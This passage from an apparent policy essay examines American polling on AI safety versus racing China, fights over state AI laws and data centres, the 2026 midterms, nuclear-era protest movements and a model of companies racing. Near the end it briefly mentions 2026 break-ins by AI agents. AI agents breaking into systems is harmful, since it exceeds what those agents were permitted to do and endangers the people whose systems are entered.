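The administration can point to polls that support its position. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. About 72% answered 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) calls this a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win.

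A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026 found less enthusiasm. In that survey, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The two polls are closer than they look, because a 6 out of 10 on RAND's scale signals only mild support. Only 44.5% of RAND's respondents answered 9 or 10, close to the 43% in Pew's top two categories. RAND also didn't ask what people would give up for the lead, so its poll cannot show that they would accept more danger to keep it.

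When people rate several goals, they put competing with China well below controlling AI and protecting workers. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important aim for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

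Many Americans also doubt that their country is ahead in AI. In Pew's poll, only 12% thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36% said China was, 18% said the two were level and 33% weren't sure. A year earlier, only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). But *People around the world see a winner on AI* reports that just over half of the American respondents in an international poll by the British firm Public First saw their country as the dominant AI power. The results may differ because "dominant" can suggest big companies and money as well as better models, and because Pew let people say that they didn't know.

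These beliefs complicate any question about giving up the lead. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may see nothing to lose by slowing down, or may think the United States must hurry to catch up. Either way, their answer would not be about a situation in which American models are some months ahead.

### Setting safety against China

Pollsters have tried several ways of making people choose, and the mildest sets safety against innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September 2026, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety got 76% and innovation 12%. The question was not worded as a tradeoff in which more of one means less of the other.

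In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI development that would manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But a voter could choose the careful approach and still believe that the United States would stay ahead.

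In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked 2,702 registered voters more directly to choose between stricter AI rules and the American lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. In a Change Research poll a year earlier, a majority had also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress, so voters were not indifferent to the rivalry.

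Politico's September poll is the best evidence for the other side. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

| What people had to weigh | Poll | For caution | For speed |
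|---|---|---|---|
| Pace alone | YouGov, May 2026 | 71% too fast | 2% too slow |
| Pace alone | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |
| Safety or innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 76% | 12% |
| Safety standards or faster AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% | 9% |
| A careful approach or staying ahead of countries like China | Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% | About 20% |
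| Stricter rules or the lead over China | Change Research, April 2026 | Majority | Minority |
| Slowing down or possibly falling behind | Politico, September 2026 | Split | Split |

Change Research and Politico both told respondents that America might lose ground, but their results differed. One likely reason is that Change Research asked about rules, while Politico asked about slowing down. Most people are used to rules for cars and medicines and don't think those industries have stopped. The polls also sampled different groups, registered voters for Change Research and adults for Politico.

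An older poll measures the effect of mentioning China more directly, because it asked the same people the same question twice. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a polling venture of the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked whether policy should help Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. About 19% said yes. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% did. The argument therefore won over about one person in seven immediately after they heard it, and two thirds still did not choose the fastest option.

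### How the choice of answers changes support for a pause

Support for stopping AI development depends even more on wording. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults, described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). According to Public Citizen, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A year later, after a summer of alarming news, a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults found only 48% in favour of a pause (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

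When Quinnipiac offered four answers, just 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. If a poll offers only a pause or full speed, people who want to slow down without stopping have to choose one, and many will choose the pause. A politician could therefore truthfully report that two thirds, half or less than a third of Americans want to stop AI, depending on the poll. The 77% who wanted to stop or slow down are a better guide to the general mood.

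The September summit does not seem to have changed that mood much. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October, after Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, most voters still thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

### The party split

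Democrats and Republicans differ little on safety and a good deal on leadership.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast (YouGov, May 2026) | 77% | 68% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | 80% | 73% |
| Rules should stay even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, September 2025) | 88% | 79% |
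| Developers should pause (Politico, September 2026; Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% |
| American leadership is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 34% | 54% |

The partisan gap on whether AI is moving too fast was 9 points in May and 22 in September, almost entirely because fewer Republicans said it was. Between the two polls, Trump began attacking people who warned about AI, and Republican voters may have followed him. But YouGov and AP-NORC use different panels and wording, so the timing could be a coincidence.

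Part of the disagreement about leadership has little to do with AI. In a poll published in January 2026, Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026) asked Americans about their country's power in general. Nearly two thirds said that China's power now equals or exceeds America's. Most Republicans thought their own lives would get worse if China surpassed the United States, while most Democrats thought theirs would not, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the think tank that published the poll. In the race models' terms, the perceived strategic loss is larger for Republicans, so the same argument about China should sway them more, as it seems to have done in Politico's poll.

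A junior-high science teacher in Utah, who calls herself moderate, told Ortutay and Sanders that she could not understand the reasoning "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it". A Republican in New Mexico said that AI would keep progressing and that the speed "doesn't really bother me".

Republican voters' worry about China hasn't made them want an unregulated industry. Only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, according to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026). About three quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow. Trump voters also opposed using the defence bill to block state AI laws, by 43% to 25%, in a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Among all respondents, the split was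 57% to 19%.

Neither party has turned AI into an advantage. In September's New York Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) notes that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. An AP-NORC poll let people reject both parties, and 39% did, while 21% trusted Republicans more and 23% trusted Democrats more. Many of the voters who chose a party in the Siena poll may therefore have had no strong preference.

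### Whether the sponsor matters

Several of these polls come from groups that advocate particular policies. The AI Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen want stronger limits on AI, and Public Citizen chose which polls to include in its digest. American Compass, a conservative think tank, wants fewer economic ties with China. It reports that 54% of Americans call winning the AI race very or somewhat important, and that opposition to exporting advanced AI chips is widespread. Gallup conducted the poll in the table on party differences jointly with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to keep America ahead in technology. *Trump and AI* does not name a sponsor.

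A sponsor can influence a poll's results through its wording. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between developing AI as fast as possible, to be the first country to get it, and a "careful, controlled approach". The careful approach was chosen by 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans. But the institute had described it as keeping dangerous AI tools away from terrorists and hostile countries that might use them against America, so a voter who cared only about beating America's enemies could easily have chosen it.

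Yet Fox News asked a less slanted question and found slightly more support for caution. Groups that want a race and groups that want restraint get similar results when they poll on rules. Gallup and Schmidt's organisation found 80% in favour of keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, close to Quinnipiac's 86%. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative tested in June 2026. Because polls from opposite camps agree, the support for rules is hard to dismiss as a product of advocacy. The evidence of support for a pause is weaker, since the highest figure comes from an organisation that campaigns for one.

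### What Chinese people tell pollsters

Surveys in China find much warmer attitudes toward AI than surveys in the United States. *Americans are down on AI. These two caricatures are to blame* (Sajadieh, 2026) describes the two countries as nearly matched in investment but far apart in sentiment, with about 84% of Chinese respondents taking a positive view. In an Ipsos survey that used the same question in many countries, cited in the Stanford AI Index for 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

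The Chinese figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. Ipsos surveys people online, and warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The sample is less likely to include farmers or older factory workers. Foreign organisations must also use licensed Chinese firms to run surveys, and officials can refuse a survey they dislike.

People in China may also hide their opinions in surveys. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this with a list experiment. One group sees a list of harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has had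 to admit it. Support for the Communist Party was above 90% when the researchers asked directly, but between 50% and 70% when they used the lists.

Opinions about AI are less dangerous to express than opinions about the party, so the distortion should be smaller. Even after a large correction, Chinese respondents would still be more positive than Americans. But people can believe that AI products do more good than harm without wanting a race. Many Americans who use chatbots every day also want AI to slow down, and a Chinese person who likes AI services might favour strict limits on superintelligence.

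### What "public opposition" can fairly mean

Most Americans oppose AI in the simple sense that they dislike its pace, and very few want it to go faster. This opposition is broad but not very intense. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The September warnings may have raised that figure since.

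Public opposition can also mean a wish for rules, and the evidence is strongest for this meaning. Large majorities in both parties want safety standards even if AI then develops more slowly, and support stays above half even if the United States might lose its lead over China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. An official would be wrong to say that the public wants the industry left alone so that it can beat China.

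These polls do not show that Americans have agreed to come second. The majority in Change Research's poll accepted only a possible loss of the lead, and Politico's respondents were divided. "Falling behind" could mean losing three months of a nine-month lead or being at Beijing's mercy, and people would surely answer differently if they knew which was meant. The Carnegie poll gives some reason to think Americans would not give up much to stay ahead, but it was about national power in general.

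Americans can want to slow AI down without trusting Beijing to keep a deal. In the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents, and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. A president who offered strict rules at home and an agreement abroad that inspectors could check would be closer to what voters say they want than one who offered an all-out race or a unilateral stop.

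## Why public opposition has changed little policy

American developers need no federal licence to train a more powerful model, so the work continues unless the federal government stops it. A law to stop it has to pass both chambers of Congress and then survive the president's veto, and opponents of a slowdown can block it at any of these stages. The public opposition has done much better when the administration needs something from others, such as a vote to block state laws or a town's permission to build, and the opposition only has to prevent it.

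### Few people vote on AI

Politicians care less about how many people agree with a policy than about how many would change their vote over it. Suppose 71 voters in 100 want AI to slow down, but only one would switch parties because of it. A candidate who ignores all 71 loses one vote to the other side, which shifts the margin by two votes, and a jump in grocery prices can easily shift it more.

Polls after the November 2026 midterm elections also suggest that AI decided few people's votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who found that 1% of respondents named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of all the options. But when the firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In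 PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy.

In a January 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which Public Citizen includes in its digest, 76% of respondents said they would prefer a candidate who supported regulating AI. They may well have meant it, but each has only one vote and many other issues to consider when casting it.

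The 1% figure probably understates AI's effect, because people angry that a data centre has raised their electricity bill will tell pollsters that their issue is the cost of living. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at the same Newsweek event as Buchanan that voters were not angry about one specific thing AI had done, but felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control".

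Voters also lack a party to turn to. They trust Republicans and Democrats about equally on AI, and the two parties' politicians often hold similar views. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but differed clearly on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A candidate's party could therefore guide voters who wanted to keep a data centre out of their county, but it was little help to those who wanted safety tests for powerful models.

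### What a president can do alone

Trump can sign an executive order in an afternoon, but Congress has to pass a law to undo it. If he vetoes the bill, Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep an order in place even if most of the country dislikes it. But an order cannot repeal a state law or spend money Congress has not approved, and the next president can cancel it, as Trump cancelled Biden's.

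Presidents have even more freedom when they invoke national security. Congress has given the executive branch wide discretion over export controls, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a president about foreign threats. The relevant evidence is often secret, so voters cannot check a claim that China is about to pull ahead. Voters in 1960 likewise could not see the U-2 photographs that cast doubt on the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

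Trump is also unusually willing to be unpopular. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) lists AI, tariffs and the war in Iran as issues on which Trump sided with a minority. In a September poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 57% rated his handling of AI poorly, up 7 points since March, and 23% approved. The Constitution bars him from a third term, so any electoral penalty falls on his party. If he defies the public on tariffs as well, competition with China may explain less of his defiance on AI than his speeches suggest.

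### An economy that leans on AI

The White House told Zapler in reply that Trump's instincts had helped deliver "trillions in job-creating investments". Much recent American investment has gone into AI. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that spending on information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of the economy but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year.

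That number exaggerates the dependence because much of the equipment comes from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate growth. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Even so, a government that ordered a slowdown would risk falling share prices and cancelled construction within weeks. Voters would notice these losses but not any accident the slowdown had prevented.

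The public's two wishes therefore conflict. Because people put the economy first when they vote, a president has a reason to disregard what they say about AI and press on. The president would have that reason even if China had no AI industry.

### How a rival abroad helps a leader at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, parties and interest groups at another, and any deal has to satisfy both. Putnam called the agreements that would win enough support at home a country's "win-set". If two countries' win-sets do not overlap, their leaders cannot reach a deal, however well they get on.

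The following invented numbers show how a leader can change the win-set. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote.

| Possible treaty with Beijing | Senators in favour | After the president warns that China will cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A hotline for accidents | 90 | 84 |
| Shared safety tests | 78 | 70 |
| A cap on the size of training runs | 69 | 55 |

The warning changes relatively few minds, but it removes the cap from the set of agreements that could win ratification at home. The president can then tell Beijing that the Senate would never pass a cap, and tell voters that no better deal was available. Both statements are true, partly because of the president's own actions.

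The same arithmetic applies to domestic laws. Suppose 70 senators support a safety bill that the president opposes, enough to override a veto. If the president persuades four of them that the bill would hand the lead to China, 66 remain, one too few to override. The president doesn't have to convince the public. When America's New Majority Project asked respondents to consider China, about one in seven switched to favoring speed, and a shift that large among legislators would be far more than the president needs.

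Putnam's main case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where President Jimmy Carter promised the allies that he would let American oil prices rise to the world level. Powerful members of Congress opposed this policy, but his promise strengthened officials who already wanted it, because they could now argue that the country had to keep its word. Putnam found that foreign pressure worked only where an influential group at home already favoured the policy. In AI, the companies and investors who gain from rapid development are such a group, and they were asking for it regardless of foreign pressure.

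The comparison is imperfect because Carter's allies were demanding something, whereas Beijing has not asked Washington to race. But a rival can strengthen a leader without making demands if enough people at home fear it. AI development also continues without a treaty, so a president who prefers speed does not need to succeed in international negotiations.

Putnam's theory is compatible with limiting AI as well as with racing. A president who wanted limits could use the public's unease to widen the win-set and tell Beijing that American voters would support a deal. Trump has chosen not to use public opposition in this way.

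### The fight over state laws

Citing a foreign rival does not always win the argument at home, and the administration did not get its way on preempting state AI laws. In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on such laws into a budget bill, and supporters defended it by pointing to China. An Echelon Insights poll taken that month for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that nearly three in five likely voters opposed the ban, including half of Republicans. Public Citizen adds that 53% trusted state and local leaders more than Congress to regulate AI appropriately.

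In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban on state AI regulation to federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected, and 17 Republican governors later objected too. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to a five-year version but then withdrew her support, arguing that states had to be able to protect children and artists until Congress passed its own protections. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

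The vote count overstates the opposition. Once Blackburn's deal had collapsed, senators gained nothing by defending a lost cause, and Cruz himself voted for removal. Still, governors from the president's own party had put their states' powers ahead of the race with China. They had state laws to defend and their own voters to answer to, and they only needed the Senate to leave things as they were.

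By November Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they wanted to put it in the annual defence bill. Trump wrote that without a single federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race". Most voters opposed this attempt too, and Congress left the language out of the bill.

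Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states concerned. Trump's stated reason was that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order did not stop New York, one of the biggest states, whose governor signed a law later that month requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California had passed a similar law in September. The order may have discouraged other states from passing such laws, but that would be hard to detect.

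In 2026, members of Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

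| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Federal safety rules offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | None | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of four leading laboratories twice a year | Not passed before the midterms |
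| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden | A duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models | Not passed before the midterms |

Within 16 months, proposals to override the states went from offering nothing in return to offering a federal power to block a model. Public opposition was part of the reason, because it made a ban that offered nothing in return impossible to pass. The alarming incidents of summer 2026 must have helped too. Neither draft has become law.

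### Bills that wait

By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Most Americans wanted mandatory safety standards, and the heads of several AI companies had just asked for rules. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, some House Democrats urged Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards. Congress passed none before the election. Johnson again pointed to China, while Trump called the executives' warnings a "HOAX" and said there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres.

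Large majorities support "safety standards", but that support also leaves open nearly everything a bill has to settle. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, outside evaluators could test models without a licence, and some state laws would be overridden. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

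A voter who wants standards could reasonably support either text. The few people who read such drafts decide how binding a standard will be, and most of them work for companies, advocacy groups or congressional committees. Here the advocates noticed the weakness and won a partial concession within days, but only because someone had leaked the draft.

### Data centres and the power to say no

Opponents of data centres have an advantage over safety campaigners because developers need permission to build. Town councils decide what may be built, and state commissions decide how utilities supply power and who pays for it. A few dozen angry residents at a council meeting can therefore have more influence than widespread opposition in polls.

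A Gallup survey in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC poll in which 63% of voters did not want one nearby and 13% would support one. Trump had meanwhile ordered agencies to speed up permits and offer federal land. He cited prosperity as well as the AI race, and in August he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

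Many data center projects have failed after local opposition. The research group Data Center Watch estimated that opposition blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that another $98 billion worth were blocked or delayed in the following three months. The energy news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled after local opposition in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about as much as four or five large nuclear reactors produce. Developers cancelled 21 of them in the second half of the year. These counts predate most of the 2026 campaigns and include some projects that developers might have dropped anyway for lack of power or money.

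Cancelling a project does not necessarily slow the AI industry, since a company that loses in one county can often build in the next. Local limits would start to affect the pace of AI if enough places refused at once, and Ohio shows how that might happen. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how the volunteer group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments against very large data centres in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, some with more than 70% of the vote. Some of these places had no project to reject but had seen what happened to their neighbours.

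Most of these voters were not trying to stop superintelligence. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among their concerns. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of home. In *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026), a Virginia Republican says the centres help keep the country competitive, but he worries about how much electricity they use.

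### What the midterms changed

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side opposing development won 40. These results are the best evidence from the campaign because people voted on the issue itself and the results are binding.

In races between candidates, the effect of AI is harder to separate from that of other issues. Democrats took both chambers of Congress, and at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms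 foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In the exit poll for Ohio's Senate race published by CBS News (2026), people who opposed a data centre in their community favoured the Democrat, Sherrod Brown.

None of this proves that data centres decided these races. Opposition to them is much stronger among Democrats, who would have voted for Brown anyway. Newsweek makes the bolder claim that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose, noting that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had booster scores. That would support the claim only if boosters were a smaller share of the Republicans who kept their seats, a figure the article does not give. Ruddock is more careful, and notes that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. Voters were also concerned about prices, corruption and the president.

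Data centres probably helped Democrats by giving people a local example of a national complaint. Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertisements against the centres. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that builders had received tax breaks while voters paid higher electric bills. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end a sales tax exemption that may cost the state a projected $3.3 billion.

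Newly elected state officials can now act without waiting for Congress. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in building data centres. Georgia's voters also gave Democrats a third seat on the five-member commission that regulates the state's utilities, giving the party its first majority since 1996.

Washington will change less. From January, Democrats can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees, but Trump can still veto any AI bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono hopes this will produce a light law acceptable to both sides. Democrats could also attach stricter rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump wants to sign, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025. That would give them more leverage than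 a separate bill, but only if they cared enough about AI to risk the rest of the package.

### What the anti-nuclear movements had

Americans have twice built mass movements against an arms race with a rival they feared. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of them died. Fallout from such tests contained strontium-90, which reached children through the milk of cows that had eaten contaminated grass. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and showed that the amount in them was rising. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In November 1961 tens of thousands of women in cities across the country stopped work for a day to protest.

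Washington objected to a nuclear test ban for the same reason it gives about AI, that the other side would cheat or pull ahead. The concern had some basis, because the superpowers had paused their tests in 1958 and the Soviet Union broke the pause in 1961 with a long series of explosions. Yet in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

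The movement could not have done this alone. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted a treaty. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the main American anti-testing group, carried messages between them and then, at Kennedy's request, helped organise a campaign to win over the public and the Senate. For once, bargaining at one of Putnam's two tables helped bargaining at the other, as Kennedy used opinion at home to secure a deal abroad. Each side could also detect explosions in the air from outside the other's borders, so neither had to admit inspectors.

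The Nuclear Freeze movement of the early 1980s was larger and faced a hostile president. It asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and that year voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum backed a freeze. Ronald Reagan said a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, and suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the marchers. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not. Most Americans supported the freeze, as did Walter Mondale, Reagan's opponent in 1984, but they voted on other issues and Reagan carried 49 states.

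The superpowers never froze their arsenals, but the movement had some effect. In 1985 Congress limited Reagan's new MX missile to 50 launch silos, half of what he had asked for. By 1984 he was speaking much more warmly about negotiation, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the marchers contributed to that. Reagan himself dreaded nuclear war, and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was willing to make concessions. The MX limit is easier to attribute to the movement, because Congress controlled the money and many members had constituents who cared.

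AI's opponents have some of the advantages these movements had. Like Pauling's scientists, more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a public appeal. Data centres are visible from the road and raise people's monthly bills, and groups such as Conserve Ohio know how to win a vote. The next Congress will be able to withhold funding from a president who wants to build.

Opponents of AI have no single demand. Campaigners against nuclear weapons had simple ones, first to stop the tests and later to freeze the arsenals, while people who dislike AI variously want safety audits, a pause, lower electricity bills or their jobs back. No march against AI has come near the size of the 1982 march for a nuclear freeze. Frontier AI has also caused no injury that ordinary families can measure, as nuclear tests did by leaving strontium-90 in children's teeth. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026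 frightened experts and made headlines, but most people lost nothing. Above all, opponents of AI have no president on their side, whereas Kennedy wanted a test ban. An agreement on AI would require Trump or a successor to want one.

The test ban also shows how a government can satisfy a movement without ending a race. Once the explosions moved underground, the fallout largely stopped and so did most of the protests, but the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Relief on electricity bills could have the same effect on opposition to AI. Shortly before the midterms, congressional Republicans proposed a Ratepayer Protection Act to keep households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. It failed, and its sponsor, Ohio's Jon Husted, lost his seat to Brown. A similar law would be popular with both parties and would not delay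 the next frontier model.

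## Whether racing reduces safety investment

Many AI researchers worry most that developers in a hurry will build systems they cannot control. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals cut safety because doing so improves their chance of winning. In practice, rivalry could lead companies to spend less on safety or accept less delay for it, and could lead governments to require less of it. These can change independently. For example, a company could double its safety staff and still give them only a week to test a model.

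### Two rivalries at once

American AI companies compete with each other and with Chinese companies, so it is hard to tell which rivalry affects their safety work. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and Trump revoked Biden's order on safety reports. A week later, Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. If American companies tested their models less that spring, the cause could have been competition from DeepSeek, competition with each other or the revoked order.

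The rivalry between companies also overlaps with the rivalry between countries. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek for customers, as it does with Google, while Washington sees DeepSeek as a sign that China is catching up. Abraham and colleagues avoid this overlap by assuming that countries guide their companies' choices, which Washington mostly does not do.

After OpenAI, another American company, released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google drew up plans to speed up its reviews of new AI products, the New York Times reported in January 2023. The leading American companies are still one another's closest competitors, because the best Chinese models are some months behind. The effects of competition with China should therefore be clearest in the US government's actions.

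### What a race between companies might cost

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the race between companies. The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the programming behind AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company knows more about safety when it reaches a given level of capability.

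A catastrophe at one company ruins them all. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. Gan's results are as follows:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
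| A common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| The best common rule for the companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research, but AI still advances because Gan assumes that the companies' computing power doubles every six months.

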